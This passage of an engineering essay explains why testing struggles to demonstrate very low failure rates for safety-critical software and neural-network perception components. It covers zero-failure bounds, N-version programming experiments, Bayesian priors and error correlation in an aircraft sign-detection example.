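That code consists largely of repeated multiplications and additions, and could be the same for a network that finds pedestrians and one that finds runways. The networks differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A few images, perhaps only one, might achieve full MC/DC of such code, but those tests would reveal almost nothing about which pedestrians the network misses.

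Tracing also fails for neural networks, because engineers can write a high-level requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres but can't break it down into low-level requirements for individual weights. DO-178C's closest equivalent to the weights is a parameter data file, which holds values that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. Developers must show that this file is "correct and complete". A reviewer can check runway lengths in such a file against a survey, but has no comparable reference for a network's weights.

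Rushby's argument from perfection fails for a different reason. Developers expect a pedestrian detector to miss some pedestrians, so the probability that it is perfect is practically zero, however rigorously they develop it. But its measured error rate gives them a starting point for a numerical target. Pai expects aviation rules to require such a target for learned components, in addition to an assurance level.

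## Can testing show that a failure rate is as low as the targets ask?

Testers can often demonstrate the failure probabilities that IEC 61508 sets for functions that act on demand, but not the one failure in a billion hours that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure condition. A test without failures is compatible with many failure rates. For example, a system that fails once a year on average has a 92% chance of running for a month without failing, so a month without failures hardly distinguishes it from a system that never fails.

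### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system with a constant failure rate λ runs for T hours. The chance that it doesn't fail is exp(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT reaches 3. If the rate were above 3/T, a clean test would therefore be a stroke of luck with odds worse than one in twenty. Testers who see no failures in T hours can say with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3 ÷ T

To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence, a test must run for 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years. If one failure occurs, the required time rises by more than half, to 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. For 99% confidence, a test with no failures must last 4.6 × 10⁹ hours.

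The same reasoning applies to demands. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list the failure-free experience needed to get just inside each SIL band. At 95% confidence it is:

| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | The same hours in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
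| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

A company could simulate 3,000 emergency shutdowns, but it can't run a machine controller for 3,400 years. IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4. But Daniels and Tudor point out that another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it serves. They think that demonstrating that software meets this requirement should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so.

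The 95% means that a system that just misses the target would pass the test only about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the tested system meets the target, because that also depends on how likely the system seemed to meet it before the test. The same bound determines how many miles an automated vehicle must drive and how many images a neural network's test set must contain.

### Life tests, bug fixing and slow systems

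Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to test a control program that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, or about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The ten-hour figure is equivalent to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit.

In a life test, engineers run several copies of a system until some of them fail. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Ten copies running at once would take an average of 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

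Developers usually fix the bugs they find during testing, and a "reliability growth model" uses the history of fixes to predict the failure rate after the latest one. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program, A1, failed on 11% of inputs after its second fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. The fitted trend implies that each further fix divides the failure probability by about four, so the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target.

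The 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take 340,000 years. (The match with the figure for the zero-failure bound is a coincidence.) For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that a trend seen over six fixes continues while the failure probability falls by another factor of more than 10¹¹.

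There is an exception for systems that handle few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same ten-hour requirement is:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

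Flight control software can't benefit, because it needs at least about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also warn that the table is optimistic, because slow systems tend to do more work on each input and testers must check every answer, which can take longer than producing it.

### How much should a clean record persuade anyone?

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) approached the problem with Bayesian statistics. An observer starts with a "prior" belief about how probable different failure rates are, then updates it with the test results.

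Suppose the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all possible rates gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

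Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was built. They therefore worked backwards, asking what somebody would have to believe before a failure-free 1,000-hour test to give the system an even chance of running for a million hours after it without failing. One prior belief that meets this condition already put the chance at 45.8% before the test, and another put it at 49.9%, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief in both cases.

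Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they never set a general limit on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, though people often cite them for one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They say it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of reactor protection code and to an air traffic control network. Faster computers have also made far longer tests possible. The proposed British version of the EPR, a nuclear reactor, needed a protection system that fails on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B's protection system. Testers would need three billion failure-free demands to support this. If each simulated demand took one second, a hundred machines could run them in about a year.

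Doubts about the test then become more important. The simulator may not behave like the plant, or the "oracle" that marks each answer right or wrong may be built on the same misunderstanding as the program. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle would miss a dangerous error, running more tests with the same oracle won't reduce that chance.

Littlewood and Strigini also disagree with two common reactions to their work. Some engineers want to stop using probabilities for design faults. Others say that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, aviation was right to certify software without demonstrating it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about probability.

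### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Redundancy lets two ordinary hardware channels achieve a failure rate that nobody could confirm by testing. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli show why this is attractive. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the failures are not independent, the hourly rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

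Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

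Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), and the difference is far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

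Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students objected. They said that the experiment's student programmers had followed a "casual programming process" and that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, identical faults had been rare.

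Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, apparently unrelated faults in different parts of two programs had also caused joint failures. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that its programs were practically the same. A separate experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs and one of the critics among the researchers, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults from the Knight and Leveson experiment and concluded that small changes to the development environment would do little to prevent joint failures.

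The reply is convincing on independence, but N-version programming can still be worthwhile. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs failed on about 40 in a million inputs, 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, so multiplying their individual failure rates would have overstated the benefit of voting more than thirtyfold.

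AI coding tools have made extra versions easy to produce, and researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents based on 23 language models and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. Voting among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

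*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all of them.

Better experiments can't establish independence at the level aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine two software versions that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. If they failed independently, the joint rate would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times lower. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure, so the researchers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the versions were independent.

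### Combining prior evidence with tests

Assessors usually know something about a program before they test it. They may have formal proofs, code reviews and the developers' record on similar projects. But it is hard to turn this evidence into a complete prior, which would have to give a probability for every possible failure rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the lowest confidence.

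Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that a program has no dangerous faults, and has no further opinion. The target is a probability of failure on demand of no more than b. In the worst case, all the remaining probability lies just above b, because such a program misses the target but is as hard as possible to catch. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the target is met ≥ θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

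For b = 10⁻⁴, the edge of SIL 4, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior belief that the program is faultless | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,000 |
| 50% | 29,000 |
| 80% | 16,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

The ordinary bound requires 30,000 failure-free tests. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing needs a quarter as many, while one who is only 10% sure needs more. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no tests, so the claim depends entirely on judgement.

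Even with prior evidence of this kind, the hardest targets take too long to verify by testing. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, an assessor who is 90% sure still needs about 750 million failure-free hours, or 85,000 years. Nobody expects a pedestrian detector to be perfect, so its θ is zero and the formula gives no confidence however long the test. The assessor would need to start from a different belief, such as a probability that the network's error rate is below some small value.

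The method is more useful for predicting how a system will perform in the near future. With a 90% prior belief in faultlessness and t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t₀ hours is at least 97%, and the chance of surviving ten times as long is at least 93%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who began by treating all rates as equally plausible, would put these chances at 50% and 9%. Rushby and colleagues' proposal that certifiers start with a few aeroplanes and allow a larger fleet after each failure-free period rests on this mathematics. But the high probabilities come mostly from the 90% prior, so they are unjustified if that prior is unjustified.

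Researchers are still extending the method. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers tests whose outcomes may be correlated, whereas the standard calculation assumes they are independent.

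### A simple channel that may be perfect

Many protection systems have two channels, one complex and one simple, either of which can shut the plant down. Multiplying their failure probabilities isn't safe, because a demand that is difficult for the complex channel may also be difficult for the simple one.

Littlewood and Rushby found a quantity that can be multiplied. They replace B's failure rate with the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. Whether B is perfect is settled before any demand arrives, so a difficult demand can't make it less likely. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, which gives

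P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If tests show that A fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and assessors put the chance that B is imperfect at 1%, the pair fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. At 95% confidence, testing A takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, whereas testing the pair directly to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

With stronger assumptions, the argument could reach aviation's target. Showing that a channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred rigs could complete in about four months. Rushby roughly estimated that level A software has a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. If a simple backup achieved that, multiplying the two figures would give 10⁻⁹ per hour.

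This argument, like Rushby's about level A software, depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody even records how often properties that engineers "proved" turn out to be false. B must also be simple enough that one could reasonably believe it is perfect.

Multiplying the two numbers is also valid only if doubts about A and B are unrelated. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the engineers have misunderstood the plant, and that if they have, A fails on one demand in ten and B is certainly imperfect. This possibility alone adds 10⁻⁴ to the bound, ten times the 10⁻⁵ in the protection example. Assessors therefore need evidence that the requirements are right, as well as evidence about each channel.

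### Claims from operating history

A product that has been in service for years may have accumulated more hours than any test could provide. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 explains how to use such a history to support a "proven in use" claim, with the same mathematics as the zero-failure bound. The annex describes this approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems and compilers, in a passage quoted in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016), a talk based on Ladkin's work with Littlewood. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) judges that the annex is not a helpful guide.

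An operating system is also Ladkin and Littlewood's main example of a claim that fails. A company wants to use one in a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million hours in which the function never failed, well above the 30 million the bound requires. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so the mathematics has to count the entire sequence of events from start-up to shut-down, including their relative timing, as one input. Each sequence has probably occurred only once, and the company has no way to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution.

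The new inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Some critical software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. The supplier may leave this mode out of its logs as irrelevant. If the combination occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, the software will fail there, even though every other input matches the history. This problem is much harder for a network that reads camera images, because its inputs change with the weather, the streets and what people wear.

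Engineers may also be wrong about what the inputs are. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer had taken steps to keep a program from depending on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A long operating history would not have revealed the dependence if the signal had always been available.

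Someone must also have noticed every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, a log of T hours with no reported failures supports a limit of 30/T instead of 3/T. The company's 100 million hours would then support a limit no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2. One failure can also mask another, so the log may miss the second.

The rule that each run must start from the same internal state can also disqualify a product. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. Many reactor protection systems meet the condition because they return to a fixed starting state after each demand. A function that stores recent temperatures to detect a rapid rise can also qualify if assessors treat the whole sequence of readings as one input.

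## How can a target be passed down to a learned component?

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to divide a target among a system's hardware parts. They can assign a learned component a share of the target only if its mistakes have a probability that they can compare with that share.

### The failure probability of a trained network

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines this probability as the share of inputs on which the network's output is wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

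P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and e(x) is 1 if the output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a network that reads airport signs is wrong on 1% of daytime images, 5% of night images and 40% of images with falling snow. At an airport where these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the images, its failure probability is 0.009 + 0.0045 + 0.004, or about 1.8%. At a snowier airport, with shares of 70%, 10% and 20%, the same network fails on 9.2% of images.

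Machine-learning researchers call this quantity "generalisation error". Pai proves that the two are identical for a network that gives yes-or-no answers, if every wrong answer counts equally.

The errors of a network with fixed weights are systematic. As with Ladkin's urn, all the randomness comes from the order in which inputs arrive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that an assessor needs probabilities for any fixed program because nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger failures or which inputs will come next.

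The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a working group on certification, also calls for a network's specification to include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. It bases this on the claim that learned models are "stochastic by nature" and therefore make random errors. That claim is doubtful for a network with fixed weights, because chance affects its training but not its later answers. Pai's definition supports the same conclusion without this premise.

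### An aircraft braking example

Pai's worked example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aeroplane approaches a "no entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and a simple rule then checks whether enough images contained it. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning. Pilots should see the sign themselves, so a missed warning removes only a backup and counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

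A fault tree from an earlier study of the system allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. Pai halves this because an average four-hour flight encounters two signs. He presents the result, 2 × 10⁻⁴, as a limit per flight, but the halving makes it a limit per sign.

The system has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aeroplane covers about 46 metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 metres while braking. This leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. The rule uses a window of twelve images.

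Pai's rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve. The system therefore misses the sign if the network overlooks it in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, then

P(sign missed) = sum from k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of missing the sign. On paper, a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten is good enough.

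A lower confirmation threshold would permit an even worse network, but it would also let a few false detections trigger a warning. Pai has not yet analysed false alarms and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without that analysis.

Other derivations lead to similar figures. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) considers a network that finds the runway for an aircraft landing itself. Its illustrative analysis treats failing to detect the runway as a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The limit can be this high because conventional systems check the network's output and the network doesn't operate the controls.

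If the target is an hourly rate, engineers also need to know how often the network faces situations in which an error matters. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* accounts for this in cars by multiplying the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability that the system then behaves dangerously. In the white paper's example, the network has an error probability of 10⁻³ per obstacle. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. An hourly target for a road vehicle therefore means little without a description of the roads.

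The same calculation can show that a component is not good enough. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) examines a driverless freight train that meets an obstacle, or has degraded sensor data, about twice a day. If its networks misclassify 4% of inputs, one detection module misses about 0.16% of these events. This is roughly one dangerous miss every 10,000 hours, which is too many to meet the railway target.

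### What independence is worth

The generous limit of 0.124 per image depends on the twelve images being independent. They come from the same camera within about a second and show almost the same scene, so a patch of glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next.

The effect is easiest to see with a simpler rule that confirms the sign after a single detection. The system then fails only if the network misses all twelve images. The table shows the highest miss rate per image that still meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴:

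| How the network's errors behave | Permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| All twelve images are independent | 0.49 |
| Four independent groups of three identical results | 0.12 |
| Two independent groups of six identical results | 0.014 |
| All twelve results are identical | 0.0002 |

A network that misses almost half of the images is acceptable if its misses are fully independent, but if they are fully correlated, the extra images don't help and the network has to be about 2,500 times better.

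A rare shared cause can dominate the result. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, while for all other signs Pai's assumptions hold with a miss rate of 0.1. The overall miss rate per image rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009, which a tester would hardly notice. But the system now misses about one sign in 950, five times the limit. Common-cause failures create the same problem for redundant hardware.

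Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set requirements, and that engineers must verify the component with realistic, correlated sequences. He also argues that random errors are a reasonable middle case between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. The per-image limit is still not safe on its own. Pai separately requires the system to miss no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of whole signs. A network that missed the same tenth of all signs in every image would meet the per-image limit of 0.1, but the system would miss 500 times as many signs as allowed. Engineers would detect such a network only by testing against the whole-sign requirement.

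Long runs of errors do occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recorded drive in which a detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames. If the detector had a 50% chance of missing the vehicle in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of 38 misses in a row would be about four in a trillion. The error was less dangerous than it sounds, because a gentle lane change would have avoided a collision.

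The number of consecutive missed detections needed to cause harm depends on the rest of the car. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software continues to track the vehicle through eight consecutive misses and drops it after the ninth, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1, the probability of fourteen in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. If one miss usually leads to another, the probability could be anywhere up to 0.1.

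Simulations suggest that the length of these gaps in detection matters more than the average detection rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle had fewer collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if its gaps were short.

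Some safety calculations still assume that frames are independent, including the one in *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023). *The missing link* (2021) offers a more careful method. Engineers first identify dangerous patterns of errors, such as repeatedly misplacing an oncoming car, and then bound the probability of each pattern separately for different driving conditions. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) recommends calculating the uncertainty in a miss rate over blocks of time and counting the dangerous events that a system missed entirely.

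### How much testing the target needs

If a component detects 15,000 independent signs without a miss, the zero-failure bound limits its miss rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Each sign has to come from a separate approach, because errors on images from the same approach can be correlated. If they are fully correlated, 15,000 images made up of twelve from each of 1,250 approaches support a limit of only 2.4 × 10⁻³.

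Testing the per-image requirement is different because the tester expects misses and has to estimate their rate. Pai wants the estimate to be within 0.012 of the true value, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A formula that makes no assumptions about the distribution of images requires 26,393 independent samples. Pai notes that less pessimistic methods exist, and the usual normal approximation would reduce the number to about 6,800.

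Either test is feasible for a company with a fleet or a good simulator, but only because a missed warning is a minor failure condition. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar system and concludes that it may need design assurance level B or A if its output helps control the aircraft. Level A corresponds to a catastrophic failure condition, whose limit is a million times stricter than the limit for a minor one. If engineers divided that limit in the same way, the network's share would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sign, and a test to support it would need 15 billion signs without a miss. At 2024 traffic levels and two signs per flight, the world's airlines would take about 185 years to pass that many.

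If the twelve images were independent and one detection were enough, a network could miss 15% of images and still meet even this target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. No test of whole signs could confirm that the network met the target, so the claim would depend entirely on the independence assumption, which is known to be false. For a network whose error rate is far above the acceptable risk, the white paper recommends an independent safeguard elsewhere in the system.

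### Error rates of current detectors

Published error rates are far closer to Pai's one in ten than to the rates in the aviation tables. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested YOLOv8, a widely used open detector, on 2,693 photographs from the COCO collection of everyday scenes. It found 64.3% of the 10,777 people that annotators had marked, so it missed more than a third. Many people in such photographs are tiny or partly hidden, whereas Pai's network only has to find a standard sign at short range. The figure also doesn't represent the performance of a commercial vehicle, which would use a purpose-built detector and see each person many times.

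Runways are easier to detect. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on simulated and satellite images of landing approaches and tested them at airports that the detectors had not seen. One version of YOLOv8 achieved an average precision of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average precision combines how many runways the detector finds with how many of its detections are false. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it isn't a failure probability, and a fault tree would need separate rates for misses and false alarms.

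### What counts as a correct output

To count errors, a tester needs a rule for what is correct. Zimmermann and colleagues count a person as found if the detector is at least 50% confident and its box overlaps enough with the box an annotator drew. A box that covers only someone's legs may therefore count as a miss, even though that detection would be enough to make a car brake.

Bougacha and colleagues' results show how much such rules matter. They define the range of positions and angles from which an aeroplane might approach a runway, plus a margin just outside it. One detector learned only from runways within the range, and the other also learned from those in the margin. Their scores depend on whether a runway in the margin counts as something to detect:

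| Detector | Runways in the margin don't count | Runways in the margin count |
|---|---|---|
| Trained within the range only | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Trained on the margin as well | 0.870 | 0.967 |

The two definitions rank the detectors in opposite order. One detector found 56% of the runways in the margin, slightly outside the expected range, and the other found 95%. A safety engineer would probably want the aeroplane to see those runways, but a detector loses points for finding them under the stricter definition.

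People also make mistakes when they label the test images. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four well-known collections, with at least eleven people judging each object. The original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI, another driving collection, although the KITTI figure includes regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". The new labels still omitted 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

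Most of the missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that annotators had classified with high agreement, the omissions fell to 3.6% of the original number of labels for Cityscapes and 2.4% for KITTI. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found 384 errors in the pedestrian labels of 1,497 KITTI images, about one for every four images.

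Such errors limit how low an error rate a test can support. If the labels omit 2% of pedestrians and the network misses the same ones because they are hard to see, a test would show no misses, although the true miss rate is 2%, a hundred times the 2 × 10⁻⁴ in Pai's example. More images labelled in the same way would not reveal the problem. Label errors can also make a network look worse than it is, because the test counts a false alarm when the network detects a pedestrian the annotators missed. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels changed detectors' scores but mostly did not change their ranking. The labels are therefore good enough for choosing between detectors, but not for claiming a very low error rate.

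Developers can avoid much of the human error in labelling fixed objects by calculating the labels. Bougacha and colleagues calculated theirs from the coordinates of each runway and the position of the simulated aeroplane. But the public database they started from was often wrong by a few metres, enough to make a label unusable, so they had to correct the coordinates for each source of images. This method doesn't work for pedestrians in ordinary recordings, because nobody surveyed their positions.

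### When the inputs change

Bougacha and colleagues also tested how changing the source of the images affects a detector. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images of the same kinds of approach from other sources. A detector trained on all five sources did best on average. None of the five sources is a camera on a real aeroplane, so the results don't show how much performance would differ on images from real flights.

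Weather has a similar effect. Zimmermann and colleagues used a second network to reject images on which the detector seemed likely to miss someone. In the accepted images, the detector found 84.5% of people in ordinary photographs but 71.4% in rain, snow or fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, argue that, for this reason, a safety case completed before release can quickly become obsolete.

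Even a rare condition that was missing from the tests can push a component over a strict limit. Suppose a sign detector has passed 15,000 tests without a miss, but in service one approach in 100 involves an untested condition in which the detector misses 5% of signs. This alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, which is two and a half times the limit.

Pai treats the miss rate as constant only while the input distribution is stable, and suggests accounting for this period when stating the target. An operator would then have to renew the claim from time to time.

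### Can theory replace testing?

Learning theory offers another way to bound the error rate. A generalisation bound limits, with a stated confidence, how far a network's true error rate can exceed its error rate on the training data. This margin shrinks as the training set grows and, in the classical formulas, widens as the network becomes more complex.

The classical margins are too wide to be useful for large networks. The white paper considers a network with a complexity of 100,000 on the usual theoretical scale, which is modest for deep learning. The network's developers would need about 10¹⁵ training examples to reduce the margin to 10⁻⁵.

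Newer bounds are much tighter. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a guaranteed error rate of at most 8.8% for an image classifier with 4.2 million parameters, trained on 60,000 examples. The measured test error was 0.8%. An older type of bound, based on the network's weights, allowed an error rate of up to 947%, which is uninformative. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports reasonably tight bounds on harder tasks, including the large ImageNet image collection and classifiers built on language models.

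A guarantee of 8.8% would satisfy Pai's limit for a single image, but it is 440 times too high for a whole sign if the errors are fully correlated. An ordinary test would give a tighter upper limit, about 1% at 95% confidence, if the measured 0.8% came from 10,000 independent test images. This works only if the developers have not used the test images to improve the network, so Durand and colleagues want a separate team to keep a "certification set" that the developers never see. Both methods assume that future images come from the same distribution as the ones already collected, so neither solves the problem of changing inputs.

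### Are learned components easier to assess than ordinary code?

In one respect, learned components are easier to assess statistically than ordinary software. A mature program may fail so rarely that testers never see a failure, but a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians makes about a hundred errors in 10,000 examples, which is enough to estimate its failure rate fairly precisely. As *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out, the usual accuracy test in effect estimates the failure probability.

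Many detectors also have no memory. Pai's network processes one image at a time, and earlier images can't affect its output, so it avoids the difficulty that Ladkin and Littlewood found with operating systems. The images are still correlated, but a tester can deal with this by using separate approaches.

Durand and colleagues propose treating the network as a black box, "similar to hardware qualification". Engineers would follow the development process for the network's assurance level and measure how often the network fails across its operational design domain. They would not have to explain its weights or trace requirements to them.

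*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the comparison with hardware. It argues that software failures are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the design faults behind them. The claim of infeasibility is too broad, because testers can measure a miss rate of one in ten, and with effort one in several thousand. The concern about design faults is stronger. If wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians, a detector with an overall miss rate of 1% could miss every one of them. The overall rate would conceal this, so developers also need rates for separate groups and conditions, each with enough examples to be meaningful.

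Failure analysis is less disputed. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) observes that a flaw in a network's training or structure can only produce a wrong output for some input, as most ordinary software failures do. It concludes that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis also apply to learned components.

A more practical objection is that the operational profile, which has to supply the weights in Pai's definition, is hard to estimate for a learned component. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), testing against such a profile was established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning. A plant engineer can list the demands on a shutdown system and estimate how often each occurs. A street camera can produce far too many different images to list, and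 Zhao notes that a network can give different answers for two images that look the same to a person. Developers can collect images from the streets where the system will operate and hope that the sample is representative. A moderately unrepresentative sample may not matter much for a target of one in ten, but for a target of one in 5,000, the uncertainty about the sample can easily be larger than the target itself.

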